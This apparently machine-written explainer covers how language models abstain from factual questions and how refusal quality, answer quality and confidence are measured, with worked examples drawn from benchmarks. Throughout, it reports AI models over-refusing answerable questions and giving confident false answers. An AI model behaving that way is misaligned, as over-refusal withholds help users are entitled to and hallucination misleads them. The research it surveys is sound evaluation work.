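# The trade-off between refusal quality and answer quality in language models

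## What it means for a language model to decline a question

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and many people ask them factual questions. When a model cannot answer a question, it may produce a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination, or reply that it does not know, which they call an abstention. Abstentions keep errors from reaching the user, but a model that abstains readily will also decline questions it would have answered correctly, and training it to abstain can change the answers it still gives.

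In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. According to the paper, PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. No assistant said that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters, though either would have been a sensible reply to an acronym given without context.

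Suppose a user finds "PGGB" on an invoice and asks a model what it means. There are three basic outcomes: a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. A correct answer saves the user a search. A wrong answer does more harm than an abstention because it reads like a correct one and gives the user no reason to check. An abstention leaves the user to spend a minute with a search engine, but if a model reliably abstains when it lacks the answer, the answers it does give deserve more trust. If the model would have produced the guild's name when pressed, however, it withheld a useful answer by abstaining. That mistake is an over-refusal. The opposite mistake, answering a question on which the model should have abstained, is a missed refusal.

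OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, which depends on the use. An invented acronym does little harm compared with an invented capacity limit for a lift, which could injure someone.

### Replies that resemble an abstention

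A language model may decline a question because it lacks the answer or because a policy forbids it to give an answer it has. The two cases are easy to confuse because the wording is often identical, as in "I can't help with that". In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes epistemic abstention, which should occur when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, from safety refusal, which should occur when a policy rules out the reply the model would otherwise have produced. Ravikumar leaves safety refusals to safety tests because counting them would distort a measure of what a model can do.

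According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had trained most chatbots in 2024 to decline most questions on news and politics, and not to respond when they didn't "know" the answer. A count of unanswered questions from that year therefore includes both questions declined out of caution about the subject and questions left unanswered for lack of knowledge. In research on model knowledge, "refusal" on its own usually means abstention, and "refusal training" means teaching a model when to abstain.

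A hedged reply, which gives an answer and attaches a doubt to it, is harder to classify. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, treats declining as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. It counts a reply of the form "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Where the doubt appears in the reply also matters. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, a false story that a pro-Russian network had spread. Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never run it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count the reply as a successful debunking, which seems right because a reader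 who stopped after the first paragraph would have been misinformed.

Some replies correct the question. NPR's testers also asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot they asked replied that the premise was wrong, and NPR scored such replies as successes. Wen and colleagues, however, count refuting the query as a way of abstaining, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a grading prompt that counts both "I am not sure" and pointing out a problem with the question as abstention. The same reply can therefore raise a model's accuracy in one study and its abstention rate in another. Both labels have some merit, since the chatbot declined to answer the question as asked and also told the user what they most needed to know.

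A request for clarification withholds the answer only temporarily. If one of the assistants had asked where the letters PGGB came from, the reply might have settled the question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) calls such a request better than confident information that may be incorrect. Wen and colleagues would like abstention in general to lead to further discussion or a search instead of ending the conversation.

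A partial answer includes only what the model can support. It can be inadequate even when it contains no errors. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google AI on voters' questions in two rounds before the US midterms. Error rates fell from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google AI in the first round to zero for both in the second, but the replies were often incomplete and did not direct voters to the official state website, where they could have found the missing information.

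### The query, the model and human values

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they come from the query, the model or human values. The query, which includes any text the user supplies, may be incomplete, as when someone asks "What causes the symptoms?" without naming the symptoms. The supplied text may not contain the answer, as when the question is who moved to Hollywood in 2004 and the passage describes a move to Holyrood that year. The answer may also be unknowable, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. In other cases the question has an answer, but the model may not be able to give it correctly. The survey's example is the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, which is on record, but the name is rare enough that a model may have learned little about it. A model may also abstain from a long astronomy calculation if it is likely to get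 it wrong. Reasons based on human values apply to requests that threaten safety or privacy, and to questions that treat the model as a person, such as whether it can promise to keep a secret.

The survey also writes this scheme as a function. For a query x and a draft reply y, a(x) is the degree to which anyone can answer the query, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in the reply, and h is the degree to which query and reply fit human values. Each runs from 0 to 1. The abstention function r(x, y) then takes these values:

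- r = 1, full abstention, if any of a, c and h is 0
- r = 0, a plain answer, if all of them are 1
- r = M(a, c, h) in every other case, where values between 0 and 1 stand for partial abstention

The system's designer chooses the rule M, and because real questions rarely score exactly 0 or 1, the outcome depends mostly on that choice. Suppose that for the PGGB question a is 0.9, c is 0.2 and h is 1. If the rule is to abstain whenever any value is below 0.5, the system abstains. If the rule is to average the values, the score is 0.7 and the system may well answer, because the question's harmlessness has made up for the model's ignorance. That is the wrong result for a question of fact. Wen and colleagues allow either rule, and their framework is more useful for identifying reasons to abstain than for deciding when to do so. Still, the example suggests why designers should not combine lack of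 knowledge and breach of policy into a single score.

### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

Apart from policy, a model has two reasons to abstain. The question may have no answer as it stands, or it may have one that the model does not know. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, similarly distinguishes what no human knows from what a particular model's parameters lack. It also notes that a model may produce a fact correctly under one wording of a question and miss it under another, so whether a model "knows" something is not always a yes-or-no matter.

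AbstentionBench, a collection of test questions that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, shows how varied unanswerable questions are. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes it as covering questions that omit a necessary premise, rest on a false premise, allow several readings, ask for a subjective judgement, concern something nobody currently knows, or have answers that have changed since the model's training. The last group fits badly, because those questions do have answers, which current news would supply. The collection pairs unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so a model cannot score well by abstaining on everything. In the sample that paper uses, 3,678 of 8,220 prompts (44.7%) are unanswerable.

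Some questions have a correct answer that the model does not have. In the 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate*, researchers asked an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and began the instruction for the reply with "If you know". The model gave three wrong dates in three attempts.

Language models have large gaps in their knowledge, and different models share most of them. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested several model families on a set of facts, many of them obscure, and found that every model lacked between 67% and 93% of the facts in each language. For any two families, the facts that both lacked made up 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one lacked, which is more overlap than gaps of that size would produce by chance. Asking a second model therefore often doesn't help. Longer reasoning did not help much either.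 In every model, at least 98.8% of the reasoning text spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer.

The user's next step depends on whether the question is unanswerable or the model just doesn't know the answer. A good abstention on an unanswerable question points out the missing detail or false premise, and searching is no substitute for that. If the model just doesn't know the answer, the user, or the system on the user's behalf, should look elsewhere.

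### Memory, documents and training

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall unaided from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system also searches for documents relevant to the question and puts what it finds in the prompt before the model answers. A page from the guild's own website would make the PGGB question easy. But Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* that models given only irrelevant documents tend to abstain, even on questions they could have answered from memory.

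Confidence is a numerical estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on example prompts paired with the replies its developers want. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both change how often a model abstains. Developers can include "I don't know" in the fine-tuning examples, and Wen and colleagues report that this improves abstention but can also lead to over-refusal. In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on how responses are scored. Ravikumar observes that a common training set of mathematics problems rewards only a correct final answer, which means a model can earn a reward by guessing but not by declining.

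### What more abstention costs

Refusal quality depends on whether a model declines the questions it should and gives the right reason for declining. Answer quality depends on how many correct answers the model gives and how reliable its answers are. Declining more questions can improve refusal quality but lower answer quality.

A system can decline a question by withholding an answer that the model has already produced. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer 4,326 factual questions, and then added a check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The check reduced the number of both wrong and correct answers for all four models. Because the check never rewrites an answer, the missing correct answers are ones the system withheld,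 and a looser check would bring some of them back.

Training a model to refuse can also change how well it answers, because training changes the weights that produce its answers. The model may get better at choosing which questions to decline but worse at answering the rest, and loosening a refusal threshold won't restore the lost quality. Zhou and colleagues found that better refusals do not necessarily raise overall accuracy.

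Outside the laboratory the two losses are difficult to tell apart. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on false claims in the news. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of prompts that ten leading chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while the share of replies repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Correct debunkings rose as well, as The Decoder noted. If every reply that was neither silent nor false counts as a debunking, they went from 51% to 65%. So the chatbots became more useful and more harmful at once. (The rate of false claims has since come down: NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at a little over 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026.)

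Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share of false claims rose from about 26% to 35%. One explanation is that the newly answered prompts were harder. If the chatbots' error rate on the prompts they already answered had stayed the same, they would have had to get about 55% of the newly answered ones wrong to reach the new total. NewsGuard favours another explanation, that the chatbots had begun to search the web and repeated claims from unreliable sources, which could have made previously correct answers wrong. The yearly totals are consistent with either explanation or a mix of both. Distinguishing them would require asking both versions of a chatbot the same questions, then counting errors on questions the old version answered correctly separately from errors on questions it declined.

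## How refusal quality and answer quality are defined

Counting errors in that way requires knowing whether the model should have answered each question and what it did. Combining the two kinds of question with the three basic outcomes gives a table with six cells, which Zhou and colleagues label A to F. The usual measures of refusal quality and answer quality are ratios of the counts in these cells.

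| | Correct answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** | A | B | C |
| **Should refuse** | D | E | F |

Cell B contains over-refusals, and cell F contains missed refusals. Cell C contains wrong answers to questions labeled as known to the model, and cell D contains correct answers to questions labeled as unknown. These apparent contradictions occur regularly because of where the row labels come from.

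Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, a set of questions, each with ten irrelevant documents attached. They published rates instead of counts, but these counts for 300 questions fit the rates: A = 22, B = 54, C = 76, D = 10, E = 55 and F = 83. By these counts, the model should have answered 152 questions and refused 148.

| Measure | Formula | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
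| Answer precision | (A + D) / (A + C + D + F) | 32/191 = 0.168 |
| Answer recall | (A + D) / (A + D + B) | 32/86 = 0.372 |
| Refusal precision | E / (B + E) | 55/109 = 0.505 |
| Refusal recall | E / (E + C + F) | 55/214 = 0.257 |
| Over-refusal rate | B / (A + B + C) | 54/152 = 0.355 |
| Overall accuracy | (A + D + E) / N | 87/300 = 0.290 |

All six values match the published ones. Answer precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and refusal precision is the share of its refusals that are on questions it should have refused. Answer recall compares correct answers with over-refusals and excludes wrong answers. Refusal recall compares proper refusals with every wrong answer the model gave, including the 76 wrong answers to questions in the "should answer" row, presumably because a model that answers wrongly would have done better to refuse.

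Zhou and colleagues also define a proper refusal rate, E / (D + E + F), which uses only the bottom row of the table. For Qwen it is 37%, while refusal recall is 26%. Both could be described as "the share of necessary refusals that the model made", and both come from the same set of replies, so anyone comparing two papers should check the denominators first.

### Why the two scores move together

Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number called F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Substituting the formulas above gives:

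- answer F1 = 2(A + D) / [2(A + D) + B + C + F]
- refusal F1 = 2E / [2E + B + C + F]

Both F1 scores include the term B + C + F, the number of questions on which the model failed in any way. These are the same questions that overall accuracy counts as failures, so neither F1 score isolates one skill. If further training taught Qwen the answers to 40 of the 76 questions in cell C and changed nothing else, its refusal F1 would rise from 0.341 to 0.389 even though it refused exactly the same questions.

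The formulas also implicitly give an over-refusal and a wrong answer the same weight. If Qwen had guessed wrongly on 20 of the questions it over-refused, its answer recall would have risen from 0.372 to 0.485, its answer precision would have dropped from 0.168 to 0.152, and its answer F1 would have stayed at 0.231. Users would probably consider the 20 false answers worse than the refusals, so it helps to report the over-refusal rate separately, along with what Zhou and colleagues call the mis-answer rate, C / (A + B + C), which was 0.5 for Qwen.

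### Systems that get good scores for bad behaviour

Extreme cases show what each measure misses. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model should refuse 60. One system refuses every question, another never refuses, and a third is selective and reasonably competent.

| | Refuses everything | Never refuses | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 40, 0 | 35, 0, 5 | 30, 6, 4 |
| D, E, F | 0, 60, 0 | 5, 0, 55 | 3, 45, 12 |
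| Answer precision | undefined | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Answer recall | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Refusal precision | 0.60 | undefined | 0.88 |
| Refusal recall | 1.00 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Refusal F1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Over-refusal rate | 1.00 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

The system that refuses everything is useless, but its refusal F1 of 0.75 is close to the selective system's 0.80. If a share s of the questions calls for refusal, refusing every question gives an F1 of 2s / (1 + s), which is 0.95 when s = 0.9. A refusal F1 therefore means little without the score for refusing everything on the same questions.

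The system that never refuses has perfect answer recall, even though 60 of its 100 answers are wrong. Overall accuracy is a better measure because it puts the selective system clearly ahead, but it also ranks the system that always refuses above the one that never does. That order depends on the share of questions that call for refusal. If only 20 of the 100 had called for it, the system that always refuses would have scored 0.20.

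Comparisons between real systems also depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. *MARO* (2026) tests several question-answering systems on Korean policy reports, with 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. On the answerable ones, a system that never gave a clean refusal beat a more cautious system by 0.141, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Including the 10 unanswerable questions shrank the lead to 0.060, with an interval from −0.080 to 0.200, which includes zero. A test with more unanswerable questions might have put the more cautious system ahead.

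### Who decides which questions a model should refuse

The discussion so far has taken the row labels as given. Someone has to decide whether a question belongs in the "should refuse" row, and there are two quite different ways to decide.

Whether abstaining counts as correct can depend on the question alone. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,900 multiple-choice questions with five options each, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, they replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one, so that abstaining became the only right choice. The answer key is the same for every model, which makes models easy to compare. But abstaining on an answerable question always counts as a mistake, even if the model could only guess.

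That drawback shows up in their questions on Carnatic music, the classical tradition of South India, which few models know well. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose the correct option on 48.0% of the answerable questions and abstained on 32.8% of the unanswerable ones. With a prompt that pressed it hard to avoid errors, it chose the correct option on 38.4% of the answerable questions and abstained on 62.2% of the unanswerable ones. The published rates imply that, on answerable questions, abstentions rose from about 8% to about 31% and wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 31%. So, on balance, more than half of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. The answer key counts all the extra abstentions as failures, but a user would probably have welcomed most of them.

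*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a similar design with tighter pairing. Each question on Arctic science appears once with the correct option present and once with a wrong option in its place. Abstaining in the first version is a false abstention, and picking an option in the second is a false commitment. Eight models answered both versions of 194 questions three times each, which gave 9,312 responses. Because the two versions differ in only one option, researchers can measure how much removing the correct answer increases abstention, separately from a model's general tendency to abstain. The question is still answerable from the source paper in both versions, so abstaining is right in the second because no listed option is correct, not because the answer is unknown.

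The alternative is to base the label on what a particular model knows. Zhou and colleagues sample 16 answers to each question and use a scheme by Gekhman and colleagues that sorts facts into four knowledge states. The scheme uses both greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word, and sampling, in which it draws words at random according to their probabilities.

- **Highly known:** the greedy answer is correct however the prompt is set up.
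- **Maybe known:** the greedy answer is correct with some prompts and wrong with others.
- **Weakly known:** the greedy answer is never correct, but a sampled answer sometimes is.
- **Unknown:** no answer is correct under either method.

The model should answer questions in the top two states and refuse those in the bottom two. This explains the odd cells, C and D. The model can get a "maybe known" question wrong when tested, which puts it in C, and can get a "weakly known" question right, which puts it in D.

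Whether a refusal counts as correct can depend on the cut-off for how often a model must be right before it should answer. Suppose a model is asked what year a small Portuguese town opened its railway station, and the correct answer is 1887. In 16 samples it gives 1887 six times, 1878 five times and various other years five times. If a model should answer only the questions it gets right at least half the time, it should refuse this one. If the cut-off is a third, it should answer, and refusing would be an over-refusal. Neither cut-off is wrong. An answer that is right six times in sixteen might satisfy someone settling a bet but not someone writing a plaque for the station. Choosing a cut-off therefore involves a judgement about how much errors matter, although the cut-off looks like a measurement of knowledge.

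Chance also affects the measurement. If the model's true success rate on a question is 60%, fewer than half of sixteen samples will still be correct about one time in seven. If the true rate is 5%, all sixteen samples will be wrong 44% of the time, and the fact will look entirely unknown. More samples would reduce this noise but wouldn't determine where to set the cut-off.

Labels of this kind also differ from model to model. A model that knows less has more questions labeled "should refuse", so it can earn a higher refusal F1 by refusing indiscriminately. One model's higher score may therefore not reflect better judgement, and comparing models requires checking how their labels differ. The same applies to comparing one model before and after training. The rates published by Zhou and colleagues fit the same split of 152 and 148 for the original model and for the versions they trained further,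 so if training changed what a model knew, the labels were not updated to match.

### When a document supplies the answer

Suppose the system searches for the railway station, finds a museum's web page giving the year as 1887, and the model uses it to answer correctly. The question was labelled "should refuse" because the model didn't know the answer from memory, so the reply goes into cell D. A refusal would have gone into cell E as a proper refusal, which is absurd because the model had just read the answer.

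Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem. When they gave Qwen one relevant document among nine irrelevant ones, it refused no questions and answered 259 of the 300 correctly. By the same reconstruction from published rates, 109 of those correct answers were to questions in the "should refuse" row. Refusal precision, recall and F1 were all zero, although this was plainly the model's best performance. They warn that their refusal scores are unsuitable in this setting because the labels reflect only the model's internal knowledge. A better rule would call for refusal only when the answer is in neither the model's memory nor the documents. That requires a new label for every combination of question and documents, which is more work but hard to avoid if the refusal score is to be meaningful.

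### Detecting a defect and naming it

Another weakness of cell E is that it includes any refusal of a "should refuse" question, whatever reason the model gives. An assistant asked about PGGB might say that it doesn't recognise the letters or that no such organisation exists. Both replies would count as proper refusals, but the second (a premise denial) would give the user a false belief.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, built a test that separates noticing a problem from identifying it. They started from questions that came with a text containing the answer, and had language models alter the question or the text according to one of 176 written instructions. The alterations introduce six kinds of defect:

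- **Ambiguity:** a word or name could refer to more than one thing.
- **Contradiction:** the text gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
- **Missing information:** the question asks for a chief executive whom the text never names.
- **False premise:** the question concerns a "Mars division" that the company doesn't have.
- **Granularity mismatch:** the question asks for a city's average income and the text gives two people's salaries.
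- **Epistemic mismatch:** the question asks which painting is more beautiful and the text gives their dimensions.

Each defect comes in low, medium and high intensity. A competent model should answer despite a low-intensity defect, but at medium or high intensity it should refuse and give a code that names the defect. The single-document version has 1,600 altered questions. The multi-document version has 1,506 and uses ten passages that mix relevant text with noise. The researchers tested over 30 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

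A refusal counts towards refusal accuracy only if the model names the right defect. Refusal accuracy is therefore how often the model refuses when it should, multiplied by how often those refusals give the right reason. The published figures are enough to calculate each rate for four well-known models. In each pair below, the first percentage is for one document and the second for several.

| Model | Refuses when it should | Right reason, when it does | Refusal accuracy | Over-refusal rate |
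|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.1 / 53.0 | 82 / 68 | 73.0 / 36.1 | 32.2 / 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9 / 70.3 | 69 / 67 | 62.3 / 47.4 | 36.7 / 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7 / 94.0 | 54 / 42 | 51.8 / 39.9 | 62.8 / 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 78.5 / 52.1 | 66 / 50 | 52.0 / 26.2 | 17.8 / 32.9 |

The best refusal accuracy of any model was 73.0% with one document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by half with several documents, mainly because it failed to detect defects. GPT-4o, by contrast, missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals with one document, but it did so by refusing nearly everything that looked suspicious, and it gave the wrong reason almost half the time.

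Measuring only whether a model refuses would hide this. With one document, 1,064 of the 1,600 questions call for refusal, so a system that refused everything would earn a detection F1 of 0.80. GPT-4o's rates give an F1 of about 0.84 and Claude Sonnet 4's about 0.87, so the two look similar and neither looks much better than a system that always refuses. The scores differ more when a model must also name the defect. A system that answered every question with the code for missing information would get a refusal accuracy of only 17%.

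The answerable questions in this test are the low-intensity ones, which the researchers altered to look defective. GPT-4o had answered all of the original single-document questions correctly, because the researchers kept only those that every leading model in the study got right. Its 62.8% over-refusal rate therefore measures how readily it refuses answerable questions that look defective, and is weak evidence of how often it would refuse an ordinary question. Across models, Muhamed and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between over-refusals and missed refusals with one document (r = −0.78), so models that over-refused less mostly missed more of the refusals they should have made.

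Some of the naming errors are also debatable. Averaged over all models, 82% of the single-document granularity mismatches led to a refusal for missing information. If someone asks for a city's average income and the text gives only two salaries, the information is missing. A model that says so is correct and helpful, but it is marked wrong because the answer key uses a finer category. The confusion matters more with false premises, where models blamed missing information 40% of the time. If a user asks for the budget of a Mars division that doesn't exist and is told that the text lacks it, they may look for it elsewhere.

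The paper's example of an ambiguous question has a similar problem. The unaltered question is when the East India Company took control of India, and the expected answer is 1611, the year the text gives for the company gaining a foothold there. A foothold is not control, so a careful model could have had good reason to decline the unaltered question and still been marked as over-refusing.

It is harder to say how often such doubtful items occur. For the 2025 preprint of *RefusalBench*, a single expert checked 180 altered questions from each version and passed 93.1% of the single-document ones and 88.3% of the others. Four language models had to approve each altered question before that. GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro approved almost every single-document question they saw, so the filter depended mostly on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Those two models also came top on the two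 versions of the test. That may be a coincidence, since both are capable models, but a model that helped to choose the questions could well be more likely to agree with the answer key.

At least for these models, answering well and refusing well were separate abilities, and larger models were not reliably better at refusing. Among Alibaba's older Qwen 1.5 models, answer accuracy rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between the 4-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions, while refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer before it replied raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

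All of these models have successors. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) covers ten newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that require several linked facts, with and without a search tool. It gives wrong-reason refusals a rate of their own instead of folding them into an accuracy score. (A separate *RefusalBench* (2026) has nothing to do with the one above. It measures how often models decline biology prompts, which makes it a test of policy refusals.)

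### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

The six cells also require every reply to be either a refusal or an answer. AbstentionBench grades replies the same way. Its judge, a language model, must reply only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is an abstention, according to the instructions reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026). The judge also sees whether the question called for abstention, which seems unwise because a judge told the desired behaviour may be more inclined to find it in a borderline reply.

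Borderline replies are common, and small details of wording determine whether they count as abstentions. Under the grading rubric in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), a reply is not an abstention if it answers "without any disclaimers". A reply that answers correctly and adds a caution about the model's knowledge cut-off may therefore count as an abstention. If the question called for an abstention, the model then gets credit for abstaining even though it answered.

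*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a single yes-or-no label for abstention can make models that behave differently look much the same. Its experiments push five models towards abstaining by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. To count partial abstentions, its judge records separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer. Four of the models abstained in 94% to 99% of their replies, and nearly all of those abstentions were complete. The fifth, Qwen 3.5, abstained in 88% of its replies, but only 28% declined outright, while 60% abstained and also offered an answer.

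Hedging explains part of the result in *MARO* too. The system that did best on answerable questions never cleanly refused an unanswerable one. It mostly acknowledged the gap and then supplied related information. The cautious system cleanly refused every unanswerable question, but also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the related information helps or misleads the reader, which a refusal count doesn't measure. The count is also not very reliable. On 80 replies to unanswerable questions, the automatic judge agreed with human readers about what was a refusal in only 45 cases, whereas a set of fixed rules agreed in 67. Labelling errors of that size could easily outweigh the differences between systems that the labels are used to measure.

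More detailed labels avoid some of this. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which asks models about images that don't contain the answer, labels each reply as either an attempted answer or one of three kinds of refusal, distinguished by reason. A separate marker records whether the reply contains both a refusal and a real attempt to answer. The study also tracks individual questions across prompts. If a new instruction makes a model refuse ten questions it used to answer and answer ten it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same, and the change is visible only in the question-by-question record.

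Refusals also differ in how much they help. A model that is asked for the average income in a city but given only two salaries could reply "I can't answer that", or it could explain that the text covers only two people and that the figure would have to come from a survey of the whole city. Both replies belong in cell E and earn the same refusal score. *HopRefusalBench* is one of the few tests that separate them, by reporting the rate of refusals that don't identify a specific obstacle.

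## Confidence: whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

Researchers can label a question "should refuse" because they know the correct answer and can check the model's answer against it. A system handling a live question doesn't have the correct answer, so it has to estimate how likely the model is to be right and use that estimate to decide whether to answer. There are several ways to make this estimate.

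### Ways to estimate confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. This method works with any chatbot, but the model generates the score in the same way as the rest of its reply. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) notes that such stated confidence is often too high and bunched near the top of the scale.

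Another measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and taking their geometric mean stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Both measure how likely the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Kazei found that one small model's correct answers had an average probability of about 0.90 per token and its other replies about 0.86, with heavy overlap. Refusals also scored high, because "As of my knowledge cutoff" is a very predictable phrase.

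Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt in front of them. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better. A finding that one method is better may therefore be an effect of the prompt.

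A system can also ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Take the Portuguese railway station again, and suppose that 16 samples give 1887 six times, 1878 five times and five other years once each. Zhou and colleagues use three measures of this kind:

- **Agreement**, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is 6/16 = 0.375.
- **The top-two gap**, the lead of the most common answer over the runner-up, is 6/16 − 5/16 = 0.0625.
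- **The entropy measure** is one minus the entropy of the answers (how evenly they spread) divided by the highest entropy possible for that many distinct answers. Here it is about 0.18.

If the ten samples that didn't answer 1887 had each given a different year, agreement would still be 0.375. The top-two gap would rise to 0.31, because no other year would appear more than once, while the entropy measure would fall to about 0.12. So measures computed from the same samples can rank two questions differently by the model's confidence. None of the three detects a mistake that the model makes consistently, so a model that wrongly answers 1878 in all sixteen samples gets a perfect score on each.

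Counting answers is harder when they are whole sentences, since "It opened in 1887" and "The year was 1887" are different strings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The paper scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without the grouping. The grouping can also separate answers that agree. For example, when asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October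 1998. The method put these in different groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although both were right.

P(True), introduced by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), is the probability a model gives to "(A)" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The model judges better when it also sees several of its other attempts, at least for short answers. The same researchers trained a model to predict P(IK), for "I know", before it had produced an answer. They labelled each training question by how many of 30 sampled answers were correct. After training on trivia, their largest model predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on a story-completion task.

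A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. It needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples, and it may not work on questions unlike those examples. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe for correctness averaged 0.687 and P(True) averaged 0.698, both well below semantic entropy.

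That ranking of methods may not hold for newer models. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that reason at length before answering. On mathematics, averaging stated confidence over eight samples gave an AUROC of 0.814, and agreement among eight samples gave 0.794. A plain average of the two signals reached 0.842 with only two samples, and it beat each signal alone in the sciences and humanities too. Presumably the two signals miss different errors, since a model can repeat a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it.

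### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

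The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get seven right. One always gives a confidence of 0.70, while the other gives 0.99 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong.

| | Always says 0.70 | Says 0.99 or 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
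| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.978 |
| Share correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21 | (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.27 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share correct after withholding the three least confident answers | 0.70 on average | 1.00 |

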